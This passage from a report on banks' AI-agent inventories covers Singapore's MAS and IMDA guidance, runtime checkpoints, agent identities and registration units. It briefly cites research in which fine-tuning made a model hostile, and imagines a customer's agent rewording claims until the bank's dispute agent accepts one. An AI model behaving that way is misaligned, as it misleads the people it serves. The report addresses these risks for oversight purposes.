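Singapore has published some of the most detailed advice on agents' permissions. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that an agent's authority be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to another agent. People should not be able to give an agent rights they don't have themselves. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or for a named person.

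IMDA acknowledges that current access systems make some of this difficult. They usually grant fixed rights to a single user, but an agent may serve several people with different rights or create sub-agents while it runs. A bank can follow the advice more easily by giving each agent one narrow job.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, went further in July 2026 with a paper it wrote with banks and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). SAFR describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the system that carries it out. According to Fintech News Singapore, a trade publication, SAFR has four components: the agent's identity, a store of the institution's controls, an engine that determines what happens to each proposed action, and an audit log that reveals tampering.

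The engine can reach four decisions. For the dispute agent, they might work like this:

- *Approve.* The agent proposes a $180 refund to the card that the customer used.
- *Reject.* It proposes a refund to a card that belongs to someone else.
- *Send to a person.* It proposes a refund of $620.
- *Allow but flag.* It proposes a third refund to the same customer within a month.

A bank can have the agent produce a record before each action, or put a gateway in front of the bank's systems to intercept the agent's requests. The gateway is probably safer for an agent that a vendor built, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's software to report every action. But it can check only the requests that pass through it, so the bank has to block all other routes to its systems.

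The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't anticipate any. Charltons Quantum's legal commentary *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. This precaution is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction. MAS's separate AI guidelines, from October 2026, do hold institutions accountable for third-party AI, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

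A deployment with a runtime checkpoint still needs an inventory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that a checkpoint decides on individual actions but doesn't show outsiders what the whole deployment is allowed to do. Without an inventory, an examiner would have to piece together the dispute agent's authority from hundreds of rules. The inventory can state the limits in a few lines, and the checkpoint can enforce them. Ideally both use the same data, so that raising the refund limit in one also changes it in the other.

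### Agents that belong to customers

Customers are starting to use their own agents, and a bank can't register these the way it registers its own. If a customer gives her agent her banking password, the bank can't tell the agent from her or know whether she asked for a particular payment. Goh's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers in a November 2026 speech not to share their login details with agents.

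Chia also announced that MAS would develop a common "know your agent" protocol. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks that banks make on people who open accounts. Under the protocol, a bank would learn an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, where it comes from, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do and give it a separate secure channel.

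MAS hasn't yet published the protocol. Reliability will be the hardest item to establish, because a customer can confirm that an agent represents her but can't know how often it makes mistakes. The first benefit for the dispute department would be more modest. If one customer's agent filed 40 disputes in an hour, the bank would know it was dealing with software and could ask her to confirm them.

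*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that also covers who can pause an agent, revoke its authority or put things right afterwards. It separates what an agent can technically do from what it is permitted to do. A register needs both, because a misconfigured agent may be able to reach systems it is not authorised to enter.

### Identifiers for agents

Once each agent has its own account, the bank has to decide how long the agent's identity should last. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check these facts whenever the agent does something critical. If somebody had altered the agent's code, the payment system could refuse its request.

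Unlike an ordinary account, this would connect permissions to the weights and scaffold. But if the model runs on a vendor's servers, the bank could verify only the code and the model's version name. The dispute agent would also need 3,000 short-lived identities a month if it received a new one for each complaint.

The bank can solve this by giving each agent a permanent identifier in the inventory and linking every temporary credential to it. Similarly, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a national committee in China is developing standards for separate identifiers for an agent's software package and each running instance, along with rules for registration and credentials.

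In the United States, NIST is still deciding what to recommend. Its February concept paper considers adapting existing standards instead of inventing new ones. One of these, SPIFFE, gives running software a cryptographic identity. Another, SCIM, can create, update and remove accounts across several systems. SCIM could help when the bank retires the dispute agent, since an administrator might otherwise close the agent's account in the card system and forget the one in the payment system.

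The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of them and is taking further comments on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). In October, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Neither question has an easy answer. The project's first phase would cover only agents inside an organisation, so it would exclude a customer's agent contacting a bank.

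### How permissions and identities do on the five questions

An auditor can check permissions more easily than any other part of an agent. The payment system can list every right the dispute agent's account has, and the auditor can compare that list with the inventory. The list has to include rights the account inherits from groups, since an administrator may have added the account to the "Card Operations" group for one purpose and accidentally given it twenty other rights. Credential logs can also help find unregistered agents.

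Two people counting agents' accounts will usually get the same number if each agent has exactly one account per system. Counting permissions is less reliable because one person might list "read transactions" once, while another might list it separately for each of nine databases. The bank should therefore count accounts and list the permissions within each account's entry.

The manager of the disputes department should own the register entry for the agent's right to pay refunds, and the administrator of the payment system should have to approve changes to it. The administrator can grant or remove that right but may not know why the agent needs it. The manager knows why but shouldn't be able to raise the refund limit alone.

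An account is useful for monitoring because it stays the same through routine changes to an agent. But if engineers replace the dispute agent's model and rewrite its prompt, last year's account will still work, and the payment system will treat the new agent exactly like the old one.

An agent's permissions are the best guide to how much money it could lose, but they don't reliably indicate how likely it is to make a mistake. The prompt changes at xAI and Anthropic made the companies' products worse without giving those products any new permissions.

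An agent can give harmful advice even if it is only permitted to reply. IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank, that drafts memos about where clients' wealth came from. The system has no authority to make decisions, and people review its work, but a memo that left out a doubtful source of income could still lead a reviewer to accept a client the bank should have rejected.

The dispute agent could do similar harm without paying out any money. Suppose it wrongly tells 2% of the 3,000 people who complain each month that they have missed the deadline. If all 60 give up claims worth $180 each, they lose a total of $10,800 a month. The agent's permissions would be the same as before, and the calculation of the bank's maximum loss would not include this money.

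## Registering the whole deployed agent or its business use

Registering only an agent's weights, prompts, scaffold or permissions leaves out something that affects how much harm the agent can do. A bank can cover all four by registering the whole deployed agent, or it can register the use case and list the software that serves it. People easily confuse these two units because a bank's first agent is usually the only one serving its purpose.

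### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it. One example is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary request to look at a document before a deadline, while the harm is in the document, which the language model that wrote the email never processes. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming email.

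The same is true of unintended mistakes. If the dispute agent tells a customer that her claim came too late, that may be correct for her but wrong for the next customer. Whether it does harm depends on the dates the scaffold supplied, the deadline in the dispute manual and whether anyone checks refusals. Testing the weights can show that the model usually compares two dates correctly, but not that it will receive the right dates.

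The main objection is that some dangers come from the model's weights, whatever product uses them. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, newer models got much further than older ones with the same token allowance, which means much of that ability comes from the model. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made a model give hostile answers to unrelated questions, and a company that put such a model into ten products would risk the same behaviour in all ten. If the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's prompt, filters and limits.

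Much of this disagreement is about who controls the setting. A government worried about an open model can't inspect every computer that strangers run it on, so it has good reason to test the weights. A bank chooses its own settings and can test its agents in them. It should still read the developer's test results, because a rare tendency in the weights may never appear in a test on 200 old complaints. But those results belong in the component record for the weights and can't replace a test of the agent.

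### One purpose, several agents

The purpose of an agent largely determines what a mistake costs, and the way the bank has built the agent largely determines how often it makes one. A simple estimate combines the two:

expected loss = number of cases × error rate × cost per error

If the dispute agent handles 3,000 complaints a month and wrongly pays 1% of them at an average of $180, the bank loses $5,400 a month. A prompt edit that raises the error rate to 3% would raise the loss to $16,200, although the agent's purpose is the same. If the bank instead used the original software for disputed transfers averaging $18,000, with the same number of cases and a 1% error rate, it would lose $540,000 a month. A register would need to record both the software, including its prompts, and the purpose to show both changes.

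The two entries therefore need to change at different times.

| Event | Use case entry | Deployed agent entry |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases new weights and the bank adopts them | No change | New version, new tests |
| The refund limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | New approval | New limit, new tests |
| A second country adopts the agent with its own prompt and limit | Add the country and check its law | Second entry |
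| The bank lets the agent decide credit card applications | Second entry with its own approval | New assessment for the new purpose |
| The bank switches to another vendor's agent | New link | Old entry closes, new one opens |

If a bank rates materiality only agent by agent, owners can avoid full testing by splitting an agent in two. Suppose the bank requires full testing for any agent that could pay out more than $1 million a month. The dispute agent could pay out $1.5 million, so it must be fully tested. If its owner splits it into one agent for debit cards and one for credit cards, with 1,500 complaints each, neither can pay out more than $750,000, so neither needs full testing, even though customers face the same risk as before. The bank can prevent this by rating the use case, because the two agents' combined payouts could still reach $1.5 million.

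Rating only the use case has the opposite fault. A third agent might only sort incoming complaints by language, and it doesn't need the same tests as an agent that makes payments. A sensible procedure is to give each agent the rating of its use case by default and lower it only if the agent's permissions justify this.

### Singapore's "use cases, systems or models"

Singapore's central bank, MAS, ran into the problem of units when it drafted guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. According to Baker McKenzie, the draft of November 2025 called for an accurate and current inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models". It defined each of these terms:

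- A model takes in data and assumptions and produces an output, for example an estimate, a decision or a recommendation.
- A system can comprise one or more models and other machine-based components.
- A use case is the specific real-world context in which a firm applies a model or system.

Tools that only follow predefined rules, such as calculators, fell outside the draft.

The definitions are clear enough, but the draft then used the terms as alternatives, both for the inventory and for risk assessment, testing and human oversight. A bank might have an internal platform on which twelve agents share one language model and serve four purposes. It could list one model, four use cases, one system (the platform), or twelve systems (each agent with its own prompt and tools). All of these lists would fit the draft's wording.

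ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers, law firms and other businesses in Asian finance, asked MAS in its consultation response to stop using the three terms interchangeably and to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD's vocabulary might have helped less than ASIFMA expected, since Sun and colleagues found that the OECD itself uses "AI model" inconsistently.

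ASIFMA's main reason was that "risk is determined by AI usage, not the AI model". It argued that materiality depends on how a firm uses a system, how heavily the firm relies on it and how a failure would affect customers, markets and critical operations. A simple model that affects clients may be high-risk even when a complex internal tool is not. MAS had already accepted part of this argument. In its statement on the draft, reported by TechNode Global, it acknowledged that the risks of different uses may vary with a firm's scale, scope and business model.

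The sharper disagreement was over complexity, which MAS had proposed as one of three factors for rating risk, alongside impact and reliance. Most of ASIFMA's members didn't want it as a main factor. They also objected to treating every AI agent as complex. That objection is fair, because a factor that is the same for all agents can't help a bank rank them. The OCC's November framework also plays down technical sophistication.

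But ASIFMA's claim about usage is too strong. The careless prompt edit tripled the expected loss without any change in use. Complexity also makes faults harder to find, as Anthropic learned from the bug in Claude Code. ASIFMA's fallback position, that complexity should be a secondary factor, is easier to defend.

The draft's method of assessment requires information about both the deployed agent and its business use. Baker McKenzie explains that firms were to rate each item's risk before controls and again after them. For the dispute agent, enforcing the $500 limit in the payment system cuts the possible overnight loss from $14.4 million to $720,000. An assessor can estimate the higher figure from the purpose and the payment system, but needs a record of the deployed agent's actual limits to estimate the lower one.

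### Whether each agent needs its own entry

ASIFMA also asked whether firms would have to list several agents separately if they ran on one system. It warned that listing them separately could make the inventory unmanageable, and wanted MAS to give examples of how to treat agents and the systems they run on.

Separate entries are better for the bank with the shared platform. Suppose two of its twelve agents can pay out money and the other ten only draft text for staff. A single entry for the platform would either hide the two that can pay out money or subject the other ten to the same tests as those two.

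The amount of work depends more on the length of the entries than on their number. If a full entry takes 20 hours to prepare and a short one takes an hour, twelve full entries take 240 hours, while two full and ten short ones take 50. ASIFMA itself proposed a similar split, with all the required details for higher-risk uses and a minimal set for the rest. Its letter includes no figures for the "immense operational burden" it expected from a full register, and its members would do the work. Still, the concern is plausible for a large bank where each employee can build an agent in an afternoon.

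ASIFMA was also unsure whether software that the draft excluded could be left out of the inventory. The draft excluded the simple summarising of research papers, for example, but covered IT helpdesk bots and tools for reviewing contracts. ASIFMA suggested looking at whether the output reaches clients. An analyst might use a language model to summarise papers for her own reading, then later start sending the summaries to investors. The software would be the same, so only a record of its use would show that it now needs more scrutiny.

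### What MAS decided in October 2026

MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026. They cover all forms of AI, which includes AI agents according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database. Firms may adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

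ASIFMA had accepted a twelve-month transition period on condition that MAS supplied templates and checklists, but it also recommended a longer or phased timetable, and it got some of what it wanted. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that firms should meet two sections of the guidelines from October 7, 2027 and two more by October 7, 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes the earlier group as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the later one life cycle controls and capabilities. The draft put the inventory among the risk management systems, so a bank should plan to have one by the first date.

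MAS was less accommodating about suppliers. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses while providing some other service. CNA reports that, under the final version, institutions are responsible for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

Outsourcing favours registering the use case rather than the deployed agent. If the bank paid an outside company to settle its card disputes, and that company used an agent, the bank might not know the agent's weights, prompt or scaffold, and would struggle to complete an entry for it. But the bank could register "settling card disputes" as a use case, name the supplier and an employee responsible for the work, and record what the contract requires the supplier to report. ASIFMA's warning about scope still has some force, because a courier that plans its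 routes with AI also serves the bank, and an entry for it would not be useful.

Xinhua's summary of the key expectations doesn't mention a choice between use cases, systems and models. MAS plans to consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful, which suggests it considers questions about agents still open. A bank can prepare for any of the three by linking its entries. The bank with the shared platform could then list one model, twelve agents or four use cases from the same records, depending on what an examiner asks for.

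### How broad a use case should be

MAS's draft defined a use case as a specific context but didn't indicate how specific. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions. Each of these is too broad to be a single use case. "Customer service" could cover both a bot that gives out branch opening hours and the dispute agent, and nobody could sensibly approve the two together.

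Use cases can also be too narrow. If the bank registered refunds for hotels, airlines and online shops separately, one manager would have to approve the same agent three times, and the total at risk would again be spread over several entries. A workable rule is to treat work as one use case if the same manager can decide on all of it, the same law applies and a mistake would harm the same group of people in much the same way. Under this rule, settling card disputes is one use case, but credit decisions would need a separate entry because a different law applies and the harm is different.

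The watchdog in the headline is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In June 2026, it was concerned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", so when something goes wrong, employees need to know quickly what they can switch off and what will happen to the work.

The answer to the first question should go in the entry for the deployed agent. ASIFMA pointed out that an immediate "kill switch" may not be feasible for some systems, and asked MAS when other measures would be enough, such as limiting the rate of actions, sending the work elsewhere or disabling only part of the system. For the dispute agent, an administrator could block refunds but still let it look up transactions and draft letters for staff. If the fault is in one country's prompt, the other country's agent can keep running.

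The plan for doing the work without the agent should be registered with the use case. If a bank receives 3,000 complaints a month, or about 100 a day, and an employee needs 20 minutes for each, handling them without the agent takes about 33 hours of work a day, or four to five people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs may hesitate to switch off a faulty agent, so the manager who approves the use case should know where replacement staff will come from.

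### What vendors publish about whole agents

A bank that buys a complete agent can seldom rely on tests done by others, because few of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index had published safety evaluations. On average, four or five of an agent's eight safety fields were blank.

A vendor that leaves the field blank may still have done testing and may share the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer has to ask. The bank should find out which weights, prompt, tools and settings the vendor tested, because a good result for the default configuration may not hold after the bank has added its own refund rules. If the vendor refuses to answer, the inventory entry should record the refusal and the date, since an empty box could also mean that nobody asked.

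On platforms such as HubSpot's, a vendor can't test every customer's prompt, but the customer can test the finished agent on its own cases. Testing the dispute agent on a few hundred old complaints with known answers would reveal more about refund errors than a general safety report would. Old complaints rarely include deliberate attacks, so testers would have to write some attacks themselves.

### Groups of agents

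A complete entry for each agent can still miss what several agents do together. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another during a test. An entry for any one of them would not have described how they behaved as a group.

A bank can have the same problem with two agents. Suppose the dispute agent can refund up to $500, and a marketing agent can credit unhappy customers up to $200. A customer complains to both about the same $180 hotel charge and receives $360. Each agent has stayed within its limit and served its approved purpose. The bank will notice only if somebody adds up payments by customer, and it can prevent a repeat only with a limit that covers both agents.

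Errors can also accumulate as agents pass work along. One agent might extract the facts from a complaint, another check for fraud and a third decide. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). Agents that share weights may well fail on the same complaints. If they always failed together, all three would be right 95% of the time, but an agent that checked another's work would never catch a mistake. ASIFMA asked MAS for guidance on such systems, including how risks grow along a chain of agents and how to judge the overall outcome.

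Reviewing every pair of agents isn't practical, because 40 agents form 780 pairs and 1,200 form 719,400. The bank can more easily look for the channels through which one agent can influence another, such as a shared memory, a folder that both can edit, or an account that both can pay into. If several agents share such a channel, the bank should give the group its own entry, with an owner, the permitted channels, any combined limits and the name of someone who can stop all the members at once.

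When a group of agents forms and dissolves within an hour, a list of its members would go out of date too quickly to be useful. The entry can instead state which agents may create or invite others, and how many may run at once. The software should enforce that number, for the same reason that the payment system should enforce the refund limit.

Some groups will include agents that the bank doesn't own. MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun has observed that many financial institutions haven't yet set terms or channels for AI agents to use their services (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). A customer's agent may therefore already be arguing with the dispute agent through the ordinary complaints form. The two could exchange hundreds of messages in a night, with the customer's agent rewording its claim until one version succeeds. The bank can't test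 the customer's agent, but it can pass a case to an employee after, say, five messages.

### How the two units do on the five questions

| Question | Deployed agent | Use case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the entry change when the risk of harm changes? | Yes, if it covers every part | Only if the purpose, volume or authority changes |
| Would two people get the same count? | Usually, with a rule for copies and sub-agents | Only if they describe purposes equally broadly |
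| Does it have one accountable owner? | Yes, with engineers responsible for parts | Yes, a business manager |
| Does it survive routine change? | Yes, if small edits create versions and not new entries | Yes, often for years |
| Can an auditor check it? | Mostly, but the vendor's weights and prompt may rest on trust | Partly, by reading a sample of runs |

Of the units considered so far, only the deployed agent can have an entry that reflects both how likely an error is and how serious its consequences would be. But someone has to keep track of every part, including parts that belong to other teams or companies. If the entry omits the effort setting or the search tool, it won't show changes to that part, just as a register of weights wouldn't.

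In a small operation, the manager of the disputes department can own both entries. Once the agent runs in two countries, each country's agent needs an owner who knows its prompt and limits. One manager should remain responsible for the use case and have the power to stop either agent. Otherwise each owner could report good results in their own country while refunds went wrong for the business as a whole.

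A use case entry helps compare incidents over time because it stays in place when the agent changes. If the bank has replaced the dispute agent's weights twice and its vendor once, the entry still connects wrong refunds from all those periods. But an approval that lasts as long as the use case is dangerous if nobody has tested the current agent. The approval should specify which agents it covers and lapse for any agent whose tests are out of date.

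Auditors can compare a deployed agent's entry with its files, settings and account rights. To check a use case, they have to find out what people use the agent for, since customers who come to dispute a payment may also ask it about loans or insurance. An auditor could read 300 randomly chosen runs from the past month. If all 300 concern card disputes, the auditor can be about 95% confident that other uses make up no more than 1% of the total. If the agent handles 3,000 runs a month, about 30 could still be on subjects that nobody approved.

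## Designing the record and counting the entries

A bank that wants to track deployed agents, use cases and shared components has to arrange the entries so that staff don't describe the same component many times. Suppose a bank runs 25 agents for 12 use cases. Together, the agents use 3 sets of weights, 5 scaffolds, 40 prompts and 30 tools, and 15 of the agents run on the same set of weights, called weights A here. The bank could keep one flat list, a separate list for each kind of component, or a record for each agent that links to shared component records.

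### Three designs for one bank

A flat list is a spreadsheet with a row for each agent and a column for each fact. The Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026) works like this, with fields for a system's source, purpose, intended uses, limitations, foreseeable misuse and data. Anyone can start one in an afternoon, and it may be all a firm with five agents needs.

One of the template's sample answers for a system's source is "IT Team + Open AI". A later search for "OpenAI", without the space, will miss that row. A flat list also repeats facts. If the bank keeps ten facts about weights A, staff must enter them in 15 rows and correct all 15 when the vendor updates the model. If each row has an independent 2% chance of being overlooked, there is a 26% chance that at least one is out of date (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

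Separate component lists avoid the repetition. The bank would have 78 entries (3 sets of weights, 5 scaffolds, 40 prompts and 30 tools), and each team could look after the parts it knows. But an auditor couldn't tell from the lists which 25 combinations are running. The weights, scaffolds and prompts could form 600 combinations (3 × 5 × 40), and allowing any selection of the 30 tools would multiply that by about a billion (2³⁰).

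Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes a bank that assesses the materiality of its use cases and tracks all its AI models in a central repository. Separate lists of use cases and models are enough for a credit score that one department uses for one purpose. An institution that uses agents also has to link the two lists, because the same weights may serve several purposes with different prompts and permissions.

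The third design links a record for each of the 25 agents to the 78 component records, for a total of 103 records. Twelve short use case entries would bring the total to 115. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a reference guide for IT departments, recommends linking an inventory of agents to one of models in this way, on the principle that "the model is not the agent".

The table compares how well each approach identifies the agents to retest after a change to weights A. It assumes that the 15 agents on weights A serve nine use cases involving 21 agents in total, and that two agents on other weights pass work to one of the 15.

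| What the bank registers | Entries | What it would retest after a change to weights A |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 3 | Unknown |
| Use cases only | 12 | Nine use cases, with 21 agents |
| Every weights, scaffold and prompt combination | 600 | 200 combinations, most of which nobody runs |
| Agents, in a flat list | 25 | 15 agents, if every row is correct |
| Components, in separate lists | 78 | Unknown |
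| Agents linked to components | 103 | 15 agents, plus the 2 that depend on them |

### What each record contains

The agent record holds whatever is specific to one agent. Every field should help with at least one of an inventory's six tasks, because staff soon stop updating a field that nobody uses.

| Field in the agent record | Example for the dispute agent | Task it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The same code that appears in the logs | Monitoring, incident tracing |
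| Owner | Manager of the disputes department | Approval, incident tracing |
| Use case | Settling card disputes | Approval |
| Links to components | Weights A, scaffold version, two prompts, six tools | Assessment, change control |
| Permissions and limits | Refund up to $500, at most 20 an hour | Approval, assessment |
| Settings, memory and documents | High effort, case notes, dispute manual | Assessment, change control |
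| Human checks | Staff decide on refunds over $500 | Approval, monitoring |
| Last test | Date, versions tested, error rate | Assessment, change control |
| Logs | Where they are and how long the bank keeps them | Incident tracing |
| Shutdown | Who can stop the agent, which accounts to close | Monitoring, retirement |

The field for logs is easy to leave out. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scored 13 open-source agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from their logs, version history and similar evidence. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. A bank that finds such a gap while filling in the record can fix it before an incident.

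Component records can be shorter:

| Component | Main fields | Task they serve |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version name or hash, parent model, host, developer's test results, end of support | Assessment, incident tracing, retirement |
| Scaffold | Version, default settings, limits on time and length | Change control, incident tracing |
| Prompt | Location of its version history, editor, original if it is a copy | Change control, incident tracing |
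| Tool | Supplier, what it can read or change, whether staff can undo its actions | Approval, assessment |

The refund limit belongs on the link between the agent and the payment tool. A marketing agent might use the same tool with a limit of $200, so a single figure in the tool's record would be wrong for one of the two agents. If each of the bank's 25 agents uses one set of weights, one scaffold, two prompts and six tools, the bank has 250 links to keep correct. Most of the upkeep is in those links, so it makes sense for software to copy them from the agents' configuration files wherever possible.

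### Finding what must be retested

Suppose the vendor announces a new version of weights A. With linked records, the bank can work out what to test in four steps:

1. An engineer opens the record for weights A and follows the links to 15 agents.
2. She then looks for agents that call any of those 15, and finds two more. Both run on other weights, but one of the 15 summarises documents for them.
3. She sorts the 17 agents by materiality. Four can pay money or refuse customers, so the bank tests them before it switches version.
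4. As each agent passes, its tester enters the new version in the "last test" field. Any agent whose tested version differs from the one it runs is still waiting for a test.

The other eight agents need no test. With a flat list, the engineer would probably have found the first 15, but not the two that depend on one of them, unless somebody had added a sub-agent column and filled it in.

The bank can also use the links to measure how much it depends on one supplier. In comments on a Financial Stability Board report, AIUC, which insures AI agents, noted that the report already covered common providers and unexpected changes by them, but wanted the risk from common dependencies to be more measurable. At the illustrative bank, 15 of 25 agents (60%) depend directly on weights A. The share of money those agents handle would be more informative, because they might include every agent that can make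 payments.

IF4IT recommends that a model's version, end-of-support status and risk all carry over to every agent that runs on it. Version and end-of-support status should carry over automatically, but risk shouldn't, because agents with very different risks can run on the same weights. A new finding about the weights should trigger an alert to all 15 owners, but each agent's rating should depend on its own assessment.

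### What the MindForge handbooks recommend

Singapore's financial industry has produced its own guidance on inventories through Project MindForge, which MAS leads. The consortium has 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital market firms, according to Digital Policy Alert. It published an executive handbook first, then a more detailed operationalisation handbook in March 2026.

The law firm Linklaters lists the executive handbook's 17 considerations, one of which is that firms should be able to record and maintain "core information on AI use cases". Ten of the 17 refer to use cases, including those on materiality, monitoring and change management, so the use case is the handbook's main unit.

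The operationalisation handbook covers the inventory in the same section as identifying where a firm uses AI and assessing materiality, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). This grouping makes sense because a bank can't rate the materiality of an agent it hasn't found, and that rating should determine how much the bank records about the agent.

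For the illustrative bank, an inventory of use cases would have 12 entries, which suits managers who approve and pay for the work. Under the executive handbook, firms should also capture changes and keep them traceable. If three agents in different use cases share a prompt, an edit to it affects all three, and 12 separate entries wouldn't show the connection. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation software, includes both a central inventory and an "AI System Profile" in its list of MindForge controls. A bank could therefore keep the use case as the top entry and put agent and component records beneath it.

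The handbook also warns that buying AI as a service can introduce new risks. Fintech News Singapore explains that this is partly because the buyer often can't see the underlying model. If the record required an entry for the weights, staff would be tempted to guess. Dutta and Moharir let a field be "unknown", "not applicable" or inherited from another document. This is better because the bank can search for every "unknown" and ask the vendors for the missing information.

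The guidance on agents may still change. MAS plans a working group with MindForge members that will cover new technologies, including agentic AI, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

### What bills of materials can and can't express

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program in a form that other programs can read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names three main formats: SPDX from the Linux Foundation, CycloneDX from the software security organisation OWASP, and SWID tags, which NIST maintains. According to CycloneDX, more than 300 tools use its format.

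A bank can use these files for some of its component records. If a vendor supplies one with a scaffold, the bank's security software can check the listed packages for known flaws without anyone retyping them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) extends CycloneDX 1.6 to the skills that an agent loads. Each skill's entry has its name, version, hash, declared permissions, and the other skills it needs. Existing vulnerability software can read these entries.

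Agents also have parts that these formats weren't built for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publishes minimum elements for SBOMs and accepts that AI systems may need more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that system prompts and the initial contents of memory don't belong to any software package. A scanner that looks for packages will miss them. The survey adds that a version number can't fully describe how a set of weights behaves.

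The larger omission is what an agent is authorized to do. Dutta and Moharir observe that a software bill of materials (SBOM) may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. When they compared formats on 16 capabilities, ordinary SBOMs scored 1, two kinds of AI bill of materials scored 1.5 and 2, and their own format, AgentRiskBOM, scored 14. The older formats scored zero on tool permissions, autonomy, human approval, memory, credentials and logging.

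The scores exaggerate the difference, because Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 capabilities and designed their format to cover them. Two of the 16, a comparison of versions and a readiness score for investigations, are features of their software more than facts about an agent. The list of missing fields is still useful, and anyone can check it against the formats. A bank would need to add the payment limit even to AgentRiskBOM, which gives each tool a risk tier but would probably put the payment tool in the same tier whether the limit was $500 or $5,000.

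OWASP is working on its own extension. Its *Inspect with AgBOM* defines fields for models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and other agents, but its table has none for the owner, the business purpose, the system prompt or a spending limit. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and the SPDX and SWID versions are marked "help wanted". An example in OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX* lists a finance agent as a component of type "service" with extra properties. A bank could record its refund limit in such a property, but another company's software couldn't interpret the number unless the two companies had agreed on the property's name.

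CycloneDX 2.0 should close much of this gap. CycloneDX announced it for autumn 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma International to approve it in December. It separates declared behaviour, such as which tools an agent may call and where a person must approve, from observed behaviour, which is what the agent did. An auditor could compare the two to find agents that used unapproved tools. Vendors will need time to adopt the new version, so for now a bank should accept bills of materials for weights, scaffolds and tools, and use its own record for what the agent is authorised to do.

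### When a sub-agent needs its own entry

The figure of 25 agents depends on how the bank counts sub-agents. A workable rule is to give a sub-agent its own entry only if it has a separate owner, credential or entry point. A credential is a login or token that other systems accept. An entry point is a way to start the sub-agent without going through its parent.

Each condition brings a risk that the parent's entry can't cover. If the sub-agent has a different owner, that owner can change it without asking the parent's owner. A sub-agent with its own credential may be able to do things its parent can't. If other people or programs can start the sub-agent, testing it only through the parent misses some of the ways they use it.

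Suppose the dispute agent now has three sub-agents:

| Sub-agent | Owner | Credential | Entry point | Own entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check | Fraud team | Own login to the fraud database | Dispute agent and two other agents | Yes |
| Refund payer | Disputes department | Own account in the payment system | Dispute agent only | Yes |
| Letter writer | Disputes department | None | Dispute agent only | No |

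Including the parent, there are three entries. The count would be one if it covered only what the customer deals with, and four if it covered every loop that calls a model. The fraud check has a single entry, with links from all three agents that use it. If another department starts sending requests to the letter writer, the letter writer gains an entry point and needs its own entry.

The letter writer may run on different weights from its parent, the dispute agent. Without its own entry, it could be missed when its weights change, so the dispute agent's record has to link to the components of every sub-agent it covers.

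The word "credential" should be defined narrowly. IF4IT counts one agent for each non-human identity, and IMDA recommends a unique identity for every agent. If the bank names the letter writer so that it shows up in the logs, that name shouldn't count, because no other system grants it any rights. A temporary token that carries only some of the parent's rights shouldn't count either.

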